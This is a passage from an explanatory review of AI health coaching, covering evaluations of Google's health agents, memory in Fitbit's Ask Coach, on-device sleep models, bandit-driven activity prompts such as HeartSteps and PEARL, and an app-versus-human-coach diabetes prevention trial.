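| Whole system, same conversations | 3 health coaches | Same | Ranked first in 67% of rankings, against 21% and 13% |

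The domain expert answered only about 39 more of the 2,145 exam questions correctly than the ordinary model, which suggests that its tools added little to what the model already knew. Yet users' trust was 58 percentage points higher with the domain expert. Users found the two versions about equally relevant, and were slightly more likely to judge the ordinary model's answers to be based on the person's data (98.6% against 95.6%). But they found the domain expert's citations much more credible. The citations may therefore explain much of the extra trust, although a user who doesn't read the cited source can't tell whether it supports the advice.

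Users also favored the complete system less clearly than the coaches did. Fewer than half of the users (21 of 45) ranked it first, and they rated it significantly higher than the separate agents only for data analysis, whereas the coaches saw a clear difference in overall quality. Xu and Heydari explain this by saying that experts notice weaknesses that users miss, but experts might also value coaching techniques more than users do. In the earlier test of the coach alone, the experts preferred it for user empowerment, which includes building trust and helping people find their own solutions, in 69.9% of comparisons. Users preferred it in only 48.4%, and they seem well placed to judge whether they felt empowered. The three experts in that test had also taken part in the interviews that defined the coaching themes, so they had helped to write the specification for the coach they were rating.

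The complete system was also slow, taking an average of 205 seconds to reply in simulated conversations, compared with 36 for PHIA. The researchers told participants in the live test to ignore waiting time, so the results don't reflect this delay. Few people would wait more than three minutes for advice on whether to go for a run, though a faster model could shorten the wait.

### What the 17% counted

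*Nature* published the study on 21 October 2026. Two days later, *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reported "safety gaps in 17% of summaries". The figure comes from the test of the domain expert's health summaries, not from conversations with the complete system. The summaries combined a person's wearable data, blood tests and questionnaire answers. Five doctors rated their potential harm as none or minimal in 83% of cases, mild in 15%, and moderate to severe in 2%.

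These are almost certainly percentages of ratings, because there were only 30 summaries and 2% of 30 is less than one. Five doctors rating 30 summaries each makes 150 ratings, of which about 25 would have indicated some potential harm and about three moderate to severe harm. Those 25 ratings could concern as few as five summaries, if the doctors always agreed, or as many as 25, if no two doctors were worried by the same summary.

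The doctors were judging what might happen, and no one had acted on the summaries. In the main text, Xu and Heydari give no matching figure for the ordinary Gemini model, so the 17% does not show whether the domain expert made the summaries safer or less safe.

The 2025 preprint described the safety profile of the same summaries as "highly favorable". That fits most of the ratings, but if a million people each received one summary and the 2% rate held, 20,000 of them would get one that a doctor would consider capable of moderate or severe harm. The 2% comes from only about three such ratings, so the true rate could easily be below 1% or above 5%.

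### What Fitbit users complained about

Google had already tried a simpler system with real users. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes the Fitbit Insights explorer, an experimental chatbot that answered people's questions about their own data. Adults in the United States with a Fitbit Premium subscription and an Android phone could opt in from October 2024 to February 2025.

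The framework is called SHARP, after its five criteria. Safety covers deliberate misuse and the harm that could result from following an answer. Helpfulness is whether users find the answer useful and can act on it. Accuracy includes understanding the question, calculating correctly and agreeing with medical consensus. Relevance is whether the answer covers everything the user asked. Personalisation is whether the answer uses their data correctly, has a suitable tone and avoids bias.

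Fifteen physicians and scientists judged safety and medical accuracy, and 18 non-specialists judged most of the other criteria. To rate safety, the specialists assumed that the user would believe the answer and act on it, then estimated how likely and how serious any harm would be. Google also prepared 19,490 questions designed to provoke unsafe or offensive answers.

Agreement on such ratings can depend a lot on how the raters are prepared. Winslow and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Median agreement was 0.05 without written guidelines and 0.75 with them. In another experiment, raters with guidelines but no further training reached only 0.22, while those who also did practice tests with feedback reached 0.80.

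After the early safety and accuracy tests, Google released the chatbot in stages. About 13,300 people used it, and 10,600 of them kept using it after the first time. The researchers collected 383 surveys, interviewed 30 users and had 20 keep diaries. Users liked seeing trends, charts and links between what they did and changes in their metrics. They disliked answers that were obvious, generic or repetitive, or that only restated what the app already displayed. They also complained that the answers did not adapt to them over time. Some wanted to ask about data the chatbot could not read, and many did not know what to ask.

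A test of safety and accuracy would miss most of these problems. If Ruth asks about her sleep five times and the advisor tells her each time to aim for at least seven hours, all five answers are safe and correct, but the last four are useless, and even the first may not help if she has a new baby.

Google responded by building an expanded version called Ask Coach, which could read more types of data, including workouts and goals, and run code for more complex questions. When it couldn't answer, it explained why, and after a reply it could suggest up to three further questions. It also remembered earlier conversations. Winslow and colleagues tested it against more of the SHARP criteria, but their results do not show how often its answers met them or whether users complained less. *How we are building the personal health coach* (Patel and Thng, 2025) describes Google's later health coach as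 personalised, adaptive and informed by expert oversight.

### How memory works and goes wrong

Ask Coach stores short notes about the user, not whole conversations. If someone says they love bananas, the note is "Likes bananas", and a later remark that bananas are awesome adds nothing. When a new note contradicts an old one, the new one replaces it. Notes also expire. The system normally ignores expired notes, but it searches them too when the user asks a question such as when they last had a fever.

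When the user asks a question, the system selects only the relevant notes, which may share the question's topic or describe a possible cause of the problem. Winslow and colleagues give the example of a person who asks how to sleep better and whose notes mention watching television late at night.

Each of these steps can produce unsuitable advice. Suppose Ruth mentions that her knee hurts when she runs downhill. If the system records only "knee pain", it may tell her to stop running altogether. If she reports a week later that her knee felt fine that day, the system could replace the note while she is still injured. If the note never expires, she may still be getting flat routes next summer. And if she asks for a Sunday workout without mentioning her knee, the system has to recognise that the injury is relevant. For injuries, medicines and pregnancy, it would be safer for the system to ask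 the user before changing or deleting a note.

Advisors can also mishandle dates. In TechRadar's report, one Google Health user's coach kept asking about a cruise that had not begun, possibly because the coach had a note about the trip without its start date.

The Personal Health Agent has a memory too, and updates it with goals, obstacles and preferences after each reply. But users in its live test had only one conversation with each system, lasting about 15 minutes at most, so the test could not show whether the memory would still be accurate and useful after months.

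### Small models that run on the user's own device

A record of a user's injuries and medicines is sensitive, which is a reason to run the advisor's model on the user's own device. A model with 0.8 billion parameters takes up about 1.6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so many phones and laptops could store it. A model this small contains much less knowledge than a large one. *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models*, from September 2026, tests whether it can still give good sleep advice when given a small, fixed collection of knowledge.

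The collection has 22 cards based on 46 sources. Each card gives a fact or recommendation, when it applies and the claims it must not be used to make. The card on sleep duration gives a reference value of at least seven hours for adults aged 18 to 64 and applies only to people who repeatedly sleep clearly less than that.

The researchers used a large model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to write example guidance from the Fitbit records of 1,500 adults. Ordinary software checked the numbers in each example against the records. Another copy of the model then read the finished guidance, without knowing which cards the first copy had chosen, and worked out which cards the guidance needed. An example passed only if the two sets matched. The researchers intended this as an independent check. It is stronger than asking a model to review its own draft, but both copies could still share a misunderstanding.

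They trained small models on 1,200 of these examples and kept 300 for testing. A trained model describes the pattern in a person's sleep and lists the relevant cards. Software fetches the exact text of those cards, and the model uses it to write the guidance. The model therefore can't make up a source, but it can still misapply one.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest model scored 0.68 for using the right cards. GPT Health and OpenEvidence, two commercial systems designed for health questions, scored 0.42, and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.29. The comparison favours the small model because the "right" cards were the ones GPT-5.6-Sol chose when the examples were prepared, and only the small model had learned from those choices. GPT-5.6-Sol still scored lowest when it had to do everything in a single reply. The score therefore measures agreement with the procedure used to prepare the examples more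 than the quality of the advice.

Physicians and medical students made a more informative comparison, because they could check the guidance against the wearable records. Over 30 cases, they gave the small model 4.47 out of 5 for overall quality and GPT Health 3.80. For accurate use of data, they gave 4.98 and 4.08, respectively. However, the raters came from the research team.

The small model receives only a person's age, sex, sleep and activity data, so it can't account for night work, pregnancy or a new medicine. It may mention other causes, such as late coffee, only as possibilities. Its guidance ends by telling the person how to check the same measure again over several nights. The researchers trained and tested the model mainly on records with no missing days, and when they removed 30% of the days, its score for using the right cards fell to 0.55.

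### Why high ratings do not show that advice works

Xu and Heydari acknowledge that their tests measure the quality of conversations and short-term tasks, not lasting changes in behaviour or health. A larger panel of experts would not show whether the advice leads to such changes, because that depends on what people do after reading it.

A panel of coaches that sees only the exercise plans can't find out how many people will keep them up, so it may give a higher rating to a plan that does less good. In a hypothetical example, the panel gives nine out of ten to a plan of four 30-minute runs a week and six to a ten-minute walk every day. If one person in ten keeps up the runs, the plan produces an average of 12 minutes of exercise a week. If half the people keep up the walks, the average is 35 minutes. The walking plan then does more good, even if a minute of running counts double.

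The users in Google's live test could not supply this information either. They were playing the part of someone else, so they could judge whether a bedtime plan sounded reasonable but never had to follow it.

Experts can also rate whether the coach asks open questions and reflects answers back, as motivational interviewing requires. These ratings are useful only if the method works when software applies it, which still needs to be tested. With a human counsellor, part of the effect may come from talking to someone who remembers you and will ask next week how it went. A chatbot can ask the same question, but people may find it easier to ignore.

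## How systems decide when to prompt and what to suggest

A coach that answers questions can leave the timing to the user, but one that sends unrequested prompts has to choose when to send them and how often to send nothing, as well as what to suggest.

Just-in-time adaptive interventions (JITAIs) use current data to decide when to prompt and what to suggest. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* lists six parts of a JITAI, and the right-hand column of the table gives an example of each for an invented walking prompt.

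| Part | Meaning | Ruth's walking prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Decision point | A time when the system chooses what to do | Five set times a day, such as 3 pm |
| Tailoring variables | The information the choice depends on | Steps in the last half hour, weather, calendar, whether she is driving |
| Intervention options | The possible actions | Suggest a ten-minute walk, suggest standing up, or send nothing |
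| Decision rule | The instructions that link the information to an option | If she has taken fewer than 100 steps in half an hour, is free and the weather is dry, suggest a walk |
| Proximal outcome | The immediate result the prompt should change | Steps in the next 30 minutes |
| Distal outcome | The long-term goal | Higher VO2 max in six months |

The design assumes that improving the proximal outcome will eventually improve the distal one. This assumption can be wrong even when a prompt improves the proximal outcome. If a prompt leads Ruth to take a walk at 3 pm that she would otherwise have taken at 5 pm, her steps in the next 30 minutes go up but her fitness does not change.

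### Fixed and learned rules

The Apple Watch's reminder to stand after 50 minutes without a break follows a fixed rule that is the same for everyone. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention to Promote Walking Behavior and Reduce Stationary Time* (Firkin, Vemuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study that starts with fixed rules and then replaces them with learned ones. For the first two weeks, the app only records data. For the next two, it sends a message whenever the person has walked 250 metres or kept still for 30 minutes, unless their calendar shows them as busy. It then uses the responses to train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation, for each of its three messages. In the last two weeks, the trees determine when to send each message. When a tree predicts that a message will fail, the app still sends it with a probability of 10%, because otherwise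 it could not detect a change in the person's habits.

A learned rule can be wrong if the app misjudges which messages worked. For the walking messages, the app compares people with their own earlier behaviour in the same situation. For the standing message, it records a success whenever the person gets up and walks for a minute, even if they would have done so without the message. Suppose Ruth gets up after 60% of prompts at home and 30% at work, but without prompts would have got up 60% of the time at home and 10% at work. The prompts help only at work, but the app would learn to send them at home. The researchers had recruited 18 people but had not yet reported results.

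Most JITAIs still use simple rules. Yang, Li and colleagues' *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity* (2026) reviewed 37 studies. Of these, 19 used thresholds or goals that rise in steps, and only two used reinforcement learning or a similar method. In reinforcement learning, software tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually favours those that earn more.

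Fixed rules can also use personal thresholds. *Using Personalized Intervention Criteria in a Mobile Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention* compared thresholds based on each student's own activity with thresholds based on a group average. The review reports no significant difference, but with 14 students in each group, the study could have detected only a large one.

### Micro-randomised trials and HeartSteps

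A micro-randomised trial works like Ruth's coffee experiment, except that chance determines whether she gets a prompt at each decision point, rather than each day. She might get one at 3 pm on Monday but not at 3 pm on Tuesday. The average difference in steps between moments with and without a prompt shows the effect of the prompts. With five decision points a day, the trial can randomise each person up to 210 times in six weeks.

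HeartSteps, an early trial of this kind, gave 44 sedentary adults an activity tracker and a phone app for six weeks. Five times a day, at times each person had chosen, the app randomly sent a walking suggestion (30% probability), a suggestion to interrupt sitting (30%) or nothing (40%). The researchers counted steps over the 30 minutes after each of these times.

Without a suggestion, people took an average of 253 steps in that half hour. A walking suggestion added 59 steps on average, or 24%, but suggestions to interrupt sitting had no detectable effect. Averaged across both kinds, a suggestion added 35 steps, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.06). At the start of the study, a walking suggestion added 271 steps, more than doubling the count, so very little of the effect can have been left by the later weeks.

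Even the average effect is small over a whole day. Five decision points, each with a 30% chance of a walking suggestion, give an average of 1.5 suggestions a day. At 59 extra steps per suggestion, that adds about 90 steps, or roughly a minute of walking. The 30-minute count also can't show whether people walked less later.

Two analyses published in 2026 used the same design with patients. *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity* (Atluri, 2026) reports on 108 people in cardiac rehabilitation, a supervised exercise programme for heart patients. In the first 30 days, a text message raised steps over the next hour by 17% among Fitbit wearers and by 10% among Apple Watch wearers, though the Apple Watch result was also compatible with no effect. The time of day, the day of the week and the use of the person's name made no consistent difference. Tailoring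 these features seems to have mattered less than sending a message at all.

The larger trial, *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* (Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues, 2026), found no effect on steps even with simple tailoring. It randomised prompts at 187,517 decision points for 287 people with high blood pressure. Activity prompts raised steps in the next hour by an estimated 1% (95% confidence interval −2% to +4%). The trial was large enough to make an average effect the size of that in HeartSteps very unlikely in this group. Participants already averaged 7,408 steps a day, which may have left less room for improvement, and an exploratory analysis found a 4% increase among the less active ones.

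Yet the whole programme, which also included goals and feedback in an app, raised activity by 489 steps a day compared with a group that had only the watch and a blood pressure monitor. Golbus and colleagues suggest that the app may have produced this gain, or that the prompts worked too slowly to show up in a one-hour step count.

### How a bandit learns when to prompt

In HeartSteps the probability of a prompt never changed, even for people who had stopped responding. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, designed a contextual bandit for the next version, a learning algorithm that picks an action for the current situation and updates its choices from the result. The reward is the logarithm of the steps taken in the 30 minutes after a decision point. On this scale, a difference of 0.05 means about 5% more steps. The bandit's model is, in simplified form:

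expected reward = baseline + prompt × effect

Here "prompt" is 1 if the app sends a suggestion and 0 if it doesn't. The baseline is what Ruth would do without a prompt, estimated from data such as her steps in the last half hour, yesterday's total and the temperature. The effect depends on fewer things, including her location and how many prompts she has had recently. In the first HeartSteps data, steps in the previous half hour predicted steps in the next half hour well but not whether a prompt would help, so the researchers used them only in the baseline.

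Each night the software combines its earlier estimate of the effect with the new data, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. The real calculation updates several quantities at once, but a version with one number shows how it works. Suppose data from earlier participants suggest an effect of 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.10. After about six weeks, Ruth's own data on their own suggest an effect of zero with a standard error of 0.133. The weight of each is 1 divided by the square of its error, which gives 100 for the earlier estimate and about 56 for Ruth's data:

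new estimate = (100 × 0.08 + 56 × 0) / 156 = 0.05

new standard deviation = 1 / √156 = 0.08

The software now has to act on an uncertain estimate. If it always prompted when the estimate was above zero, it would stop collecting the unprompted moments it needs for comparison. Thompson sampling solves this by drawing a random value from the range of plausible effects and prompting if the value is positive. The app therefore sends a prompt with the probability that its effect is positive. With Φ for the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value:

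probability of prompting = Φ(0.05 / 0.08) = Φ(0.625) = 0.73

If the effect fades to 0.01 and the uncertainty stays the same, the probability falls only to Φ(0.125), or 0.55. Ruth would still get a prompt at more than half of her decision points, for a 1% gain in steps. Better data that shrank the standard deviation to 0.02 would raise the probability to 0.69, because the rule depends only on whether the effect is positive, not on whether it is large enough to justify an interruption.

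Liao and colleagues therefore added a penalty for each prompt. The software tracks a "dosage" of recent prompts, which it multiplies by 0.95 at each decision point and increases by 1 after a prompt. It uses the dosage to estimate how much a prompt now would reduce later rewards, and the prompt's effect has to exceed that penalty. With a penalty of 0.03, the probabilities in the example drop from 0.73 to 0.60 and from 0.55 to 0.40. The researchers also limited every probability to between 0.1 and 0.8 so that the software would continue to learn and they could analyse the data afterwards.

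In simulations based on the first trial, this version earned more total reward than an ordinary Thompson sampler for 29 of 37 participants. A pilot with eight people showed two weaknesses. One person did not respond to the suggestions, but the probability of a prompt stayed between 20% and 40% even though the estimated effect fell below zero. Another person stopped responding well around 10 July, but the app did not start to cut back on prompts until about 16 July. Part of the delay may come from the nightly update, which gives old days as much weight as recent ones. For example, if prompts raise steps by 10% for a month and then do nothing for a month, the average effect over both months is still about 5%.

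### PEARL, the large Fitbit trial

Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, tested a bandit on many more people. In 2024 they randomised 13,463 American Fitbit users, who had reported walking fewer than 8,000 steps a day, to four groups for 60 days. One group got no messages. The other three got one message a day from the same library, at 6 am or 3 pm, but the method of choosing it differed:

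- In the random group, chance decided the theme and the time.
- In the fixed group, the choice depended on a survey at the start, so someone who had trouble planning exercise got more messages about planning.
- In the learned group, a bandit chose among 12 combinations of six themes and two times.

The bandit had a 70% or 80% chance of picking the combination with the highest predicted reward, and otherwise it picked one at random. It did not use Thompson sampling. The reward was the change in steps over the next 24 hours, relative to the person's usual level.

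The table shows how many more steps a day the learned group gained than each of the other groups, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Learned messages compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | +296 (140 to 452) | +210 (46 to 374) |
| Random messages | +218 (64 to 372) | +147 (−15 to 309) |
| Fixed-rule messages | +238 (86 to 391) | +135 (−25 to 295) |

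The researchers had chosen four comparisons at month 2 as PEARL's main test, and none was statistically significant. The comparison of learned messages with no messages was not one of the four. The results for the first month are still fairly good evidence of a small short-term effect. The second-month gain of 210 steps a day is about two minutes of walking.

Random and fixed-rule messages had no detectable effect in either month. The fixed rule was based on a reasonable theory, but it often sent messages about people's surroundings, which got the worst ratings. User comments suggest that these messages relied on pavements or stairs that weren't nearby. The group with no messages also walked about 430 more steps a day in the first month than before the trial. Spring weather and a return to their usual level may explain this.

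It is less clear that the learned messages worked because they were personal. Compared with the random group, the learned group got about 10% more messages on the theme of ability, which users in general rated well, and 7% more afternoon messages. If nearly everyone responds better to those, the bandit may mostly have found better messages for the average user. A fifth group that always got the best average message would have helped separate the two explanations.

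The analysis included only 7,711 people, or 57% of those randomised. The others walked too much at the start, withdrew or had too little data. It included 55% of the group without messages and 59% of the learned group, so the comparison between these two groups is slightly less reliable than the comparison between the learned and random messages. Most of the researchers worked at Google, which owns Fitbit, and the data are not public.

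### Whether adapting the prompts helps

Other evidence also points to small average gains from prompts. In *NudgeRank* (2024), 84,764 users of a health app got daily personalised messages for 12 weeks and took 6.17% more steps than users who got none. But this comparison measures the combined effect of sending messages and selecting them for each user. Trials of whole programmes also combine these effects, including a trial of an automated diabetes prevention programme that used machine learning to guide its notifications.

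A fairer test of a learning algorithm compares the messages it selects with messages selected at random. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison in a 60-day trial of 1,121 adults, which included a third group that got only messages asking about their mood. Across the groups, depression symptoms fell by 25% and anxiety symptoms by 24%, but the differences between groups were not significant. As in PEARL, most of the improvement would probably have happened without the learning algorithm.

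Yang and colleagues are cautious about JITAIs in general. Only four of the 18 conventional randomised trials in their review reported enough data on steps to combine. The average effect was 534 extra steps a day, with a confidence interval from −79 to 1,147, and individual results ranged from −202 to +1,327. The negative result, which was not significant, came from a trial whose comparison group had a simple step-counting app. The largest positive result came from a pilot with 39 older adults, whose comparison group watched an educational video. The apparent benefit of a JITAI may therefore depend a good deal on how much support the comparison group gets.

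The reviewers judged only three of the 18 trials to be at low risk of bias. They did not include PEARL, whose analysis covered more people than all 37 studies in the review combined. Among the micro-randomised trials they included, four found an immediate benefit and three did not. One of the positive trials, *Effectiveness of Smartphone-Based Dyadic Interventions to Increase Physical Activity in Romantic Couples*, found that messages added about 11 minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a day for the partner who received them.

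### Why the effects fade

Other studies have found declines like the one in HeartSteps. *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity* reports that text messages to students became less effective over a six-week study. In PEARL, the gain over no messages fell by 86 steps from the first month to the second, although that change could be due to chance.

Prompts may lose their effect through habituation, a weaker response to something that happens repeatedly. After the twentieth suggestion to take a walk, Ruth may swipe it away without reading it. The effect could also fade because the prompts have succeeded. If she now walks every day after lunch, a reminder at 1 pm adds nothing. The measured effect of a prompt falls to zero in both cases, so researchers also need to look at her total activity, which would stay higher only if she had formed a habit.

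Sending fewer prompts could help in either case. PEARL's bandit could not do this, because all 12 of its options were messages and it had to send one every day. A system that can skip prompts collects less data on whether they still work each time it skips one. Long trials would show whether the response recovers after a break. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a version of HeartSteps that randomises prompts for a year.

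### Unsafe and useless moments

A bandit learns by trying things, which is acceptable when the worst result is a wasted message, but not when Ruth is driving. Liao and colleagues' software therefore first checks whether a prompt is allowed, and sends nothing if the sensors suggest that the person is driving. It makes the random draw only if a prompt is allowed, so the minimum probability of 0.1 does not apply when prompts are blocked. The first HeartSteps app also held back suggestions when someone was already walking, according to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*.

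Such checks depend on imperfect sensors. A phone may not be able to tell whether Ruth is driving or is a passenger. A suggestion could distract her if she is driving, and she loses almost nothing by missing one as a passenger, so the rule should treat any fast journey by road as driving.

Illness and injury need similar checks, but the trials give little evidence of how well software handles them. Firkin and colleagues excluded people who needed medical advice before exercising, and the cardiac rehabilitation trial excluded patients who could not safely exercise without supervision. A low rate of problems in these trials would not show that the same prompts are safe for people who were excluded.

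Many prompts are useless simply because they arrive when people aren't wearing the watch. In Golbus and colleagues' trial, the software sent an average of 0.96 prompts a day, but people were apparently wearing the watch for only 0.79 of those. A learning algorithm that counts missing step data as zero steps would treat the prompts sent while the watch was off as failures.

### Noisy and delayed rewards

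Ruth's steps in any half hour depend mostly on what she is doing, so the software learns very little from a single reward. Suppose the logarithm of her half-hourly steps has a standard deviation of 1, so that counts of nearly triple or little more than a third of her usual number are common. Detecting a 5% effect with 80% power would then take about 12,500 decision points, half of them with prompts, or almost seven years at five a day.

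Software can't wait that long, so it has to use data from other people. Liao and colleagues based their starting estimates on the first HeartSteps trial, and PEARL's bandit learned from everyone in its group. This makes the early choices better on average, but someone who responds unusually may spend quite a while getting prompts that suit other people.

Long-term goals are harder still. If Ruth's VO2 max has risen after six months and 900 decision points, the software has only that one result for judging all its earlier choices. The result doesn't show whether the walking prompts in March helped or whether she simply enjoyed training for her race. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) uses earlier data and a causal diagram to design a learning algorithm for this kind of problem. The data include more immediate signs of engagement, such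 as app visits, daily check-ins and whether people wore their Fitbits. These signs can be patchy too. Among 12 participants, Fitbit wear ranged from 30% to 97% of days.

### Rewarding the wrong thing

App use is a convenient reward because a company can measure it within seconds and without a sensor. In Golbus and colleagues' trial, prompts about salt nearly doubled the chance that people would use the app in the next hour, but did not increase the number of low-salt choices they recorded over the next 24 hours. A bandit rewarded for app use would have sent more of these prompts.

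Correlations can make an app look more effective than it is. In *NudgeRank*, people who opened at least three messages averaged 4,445 steps a day, compared with 2,491 for those who opened none. But active people may be more interested in messages about activity.

Steps are more closely related to health than app use is, but they are still a poor reward on some days. If Ruth has a fever, advice to rest will lower her step count, and a bandit rewarded only for steps will learn not to give it. If she cycles instead of walking, her exercise may hardly count. A reminder to put her watch on could earn a reward just by increasing wear time. Adding active minutes, wear time and rules for illness would reduce these problems, but designers would have to decide how much each should count.

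Increasing people's steps may not be enough to lower their blood pressure. The blood pressure programme that Golbus and colleagues studied raised activity and cut sodium intake by 285 mg a day, but after six months it had not lowered systolic blood pressure more than a watch and a blood pressure monitor alone.

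## Trials of activity, sleep and weight-loss advice

Researchers can tell within an hour whether a prompt to walk worked, but a diabetes prevention programme takes much longer to test because its users have to lose weight as well as walk. The most informative trial of such a programme compared an automated app with human coaches over a year. Trials of coaches built on language models are smaller and shorter, and most of them measure activity.

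### An app against human coaches

The Diabetes Prevention Program (DPP) is a year-long American course in which coaches teach people with prediabetes (blood glucose above normal but below the threshold for type 2 diabetes) about diet, exercise and weight loss. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024) cites a pooled analysis of 16 studies in which programmes modelled on the DPP cut new cases of diabetes by 41% compared with usual care. It also cites an estimate that only 2.4% of eligible American adults take part.

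Mathioudakis, Lalani and Abusamaan (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, tested whether the Sweetch app could replace human coaches. They randomly referred 368 adults with prediabetes and overweight or obesity to either the app or a remote programme with human coaches, and followed them for 12 months. After making the referrals, the researchers did not intervene further, as is usual when a doctor refers a patient.

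The human programme had 16 weekly sessions and then one every two to four weeks. The app group got a Bluetooth scale and no coach. The app, Sweetch, reads steps and activity, sleep and waking times, location, calendar and weight, and users can log meals and medicines. It uses these data to identify obstacles, such as a full calendar, and sends a notification to match. A reinforcement learning algorithm then checks whether the person acted and adjusts later notifications. Sweetch is therefore a just-in-time adaptive intervention, and users can't hold a conversation with it as they could with an LLM chatbot.

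To meet the main goal, participants had to keep their HbA1c below 6.5%, the threshold for diabetes, and do at least one of three things: lose 5% of their weight, lose 4% and exercise for 150 minutes a week, or lower their HbA1c by 0.2 percentage points. Staff weighed them and tested their blood, and a separate wrist monitor recorded exercise, so none of the outcomes relied on the app's data. The systematic review *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* (Ekwunife, Nauta and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for each part of the goal.

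| Result at 12 months | App | Human coaches | Difference in percentage points | Lower 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met the main goal | 58 of 183 (31.7%) | 59 of 185 (31.9%) | −0.2 | −8.2 |
| Lost at least 5% of weight | 31 of 183 (16.9%) | 37 of 185 (20.0%) | −3.1 | −9.7 |
| Lost at least 4% and exercised 150 minutes a week | 23 of 183 (12.6%) | 23 of 185 (12.4%) | +0.1 | −5.5 |
| Lowered HbA1c by at least 0.2 points | 35 of 130 (26.9%) | 35 of 130 (26.9%) | 0.0 | −9.1 |
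| Started the programme | 171 of 183 (93.4%) | 153 of 185 (82.7%) | +10.7 | +4.2 |
| Completed the programme | 117 of 183 (63.9%) | 93 of 185 (50.3%) | +13.7 | +3.6 |

The limits are one-sided for the first four rows and two-sided for the last two. The HbA1c row covers only people whose HbA1c was in the prediabetes range at the start. The review's abstract gives 12.6% and 12.4% as the results for the combined outcome, but these figures are for only one of the three ways to meet it.

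The researchers had set a noninferiority margin of 15 percentage points. The app met it, with a lower confidence limit of −8.2 points for the difference on the main goal. The margin was wide, since it would have allowed the app a true success rate of 17% when the coaches achieved 32%. However, the result makes a true shortfall of more than about eight points unlikely.

Only six more people lost 5% of their weight with the human coaches than with the app. The two-sided 95% interval for the difference runs from about 11 percentage points in the coaches' favour to 5 in the app's, so the trial does not show which was better for weight loss. The trial's main goal partly hides this difference because people could also meet it in other ways. Of those who met it, 27 of 58 in the app group and 22 of 59 in the human group had not lost 5% of their weight.

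The HbA1c route is fairly easy to pass by chance. If the difference between two tests a year apart has a standard deviation of 0.25 points in people whose glucose has not changed, about 21% of them would show a fall of 0.2 or more. These chance passes would be about equally common in both groups, which would make the groups look more alike and noninferiority easier to show.

The app group also exercised more, with a median of 210.5 minutes a week against 174.4, but it is doubtful that the app made people more active. *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 250 minutes at the start for 151 people from the app group. If that figure is comparable with the 210.5, many participants were well above 150 minutes before they started using the app.

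The app's clearest advantage was that more people started it. This explains part of its lead in completion, because among those who started, 68% completed the app programme and 61% completed the human one. The gap could be larger in ordinary practice, because Abusamaan and colleagues paused randomisation whenever no human programme was due to begin within 30 days, so participants avoided the longest waits.

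According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025), the National Institutes of Health funded the trial. The researchers paid Sweetch's maker and the human programmes for their services.

### What the trial cannot show without an untreated group

The trial gave everyone access to a programme, so it can't show how many people would have met the goal without one. The nearly identical results could mean that both programmes worked well or that both did very little.

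The Alive-PD trial compared another automated programme with usual care for six months in adults with prediabetes. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* reports that HbA1c fell by 0.26 percentage points with the programme and by 0.18 with usual care. The programme's own effect was therefore 0.08 points, less than a third of the fall that a trial without a comparison group would have shown.

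The argument that Sweetch works is indirect. Human-led programmes beat usual care in earlier trials, and Sweetch did about as well as a human-led programme. This assumes that the human-led programme was as effective here as in those trials. It may well have been less effective, since only half the people referred to it completed it and only a fifth lost 5% of their weight. The app probably does some good, but the trial can't show how much, and it measured progress towards lower risk, not cases of diabetes prevented.

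Participants also could not take drugs that affect weight or glucose, such as metformin or the GLP-1 agonists now widely used for weight loss, so the result does not show what the app would add for someone already taking such a drug.

### What participants thought of it

EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients* describes a follow-up study of the same 368 people. The app group started after about 11 days and the human-led group after 26, and the app group's engagement was steadier through the year. Yet the human-led programme scored higher in every area of a 30-item questionnaire, and its lowest area score was above the app's highest.

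At 12 months, 46.5% of the app group said they would have preferred a human coach, and 31.5% of the human group would have preferred the automated programme. Each person had tried only one programme and had to imagine the other. The human sessions also took place in groups, so some people in the app group may have wanted the company of other participants more than a coach, and a chatbot would not necessarily provide that company.

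Use of the app declined over the year. Lalani and colleagues found that people opened it on a median of 98 of the roughly 330 days in the first 11 months. The odds of meeting the main goal were 2.6 times as high for people who opened it on more than 175 days as for those who opened it on 49 or fewer. The app may have helped them, but the researchers list other possible explanations, including motivation and reverse causation, in which people check the app more because they are losing weight.

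The survey at the end of the trial offers little evidence that the algorithm was what helped. Of the 128 people who answered, half agreed that the digital scale had helped them reach their goals and 47% said the same about weight tracking, but only 29% did about the notifications, the part that used AI. A scale and a step counter might have done nearly as well, but the trial had no group with only those.

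### Chatbots and language-model coaches for activity

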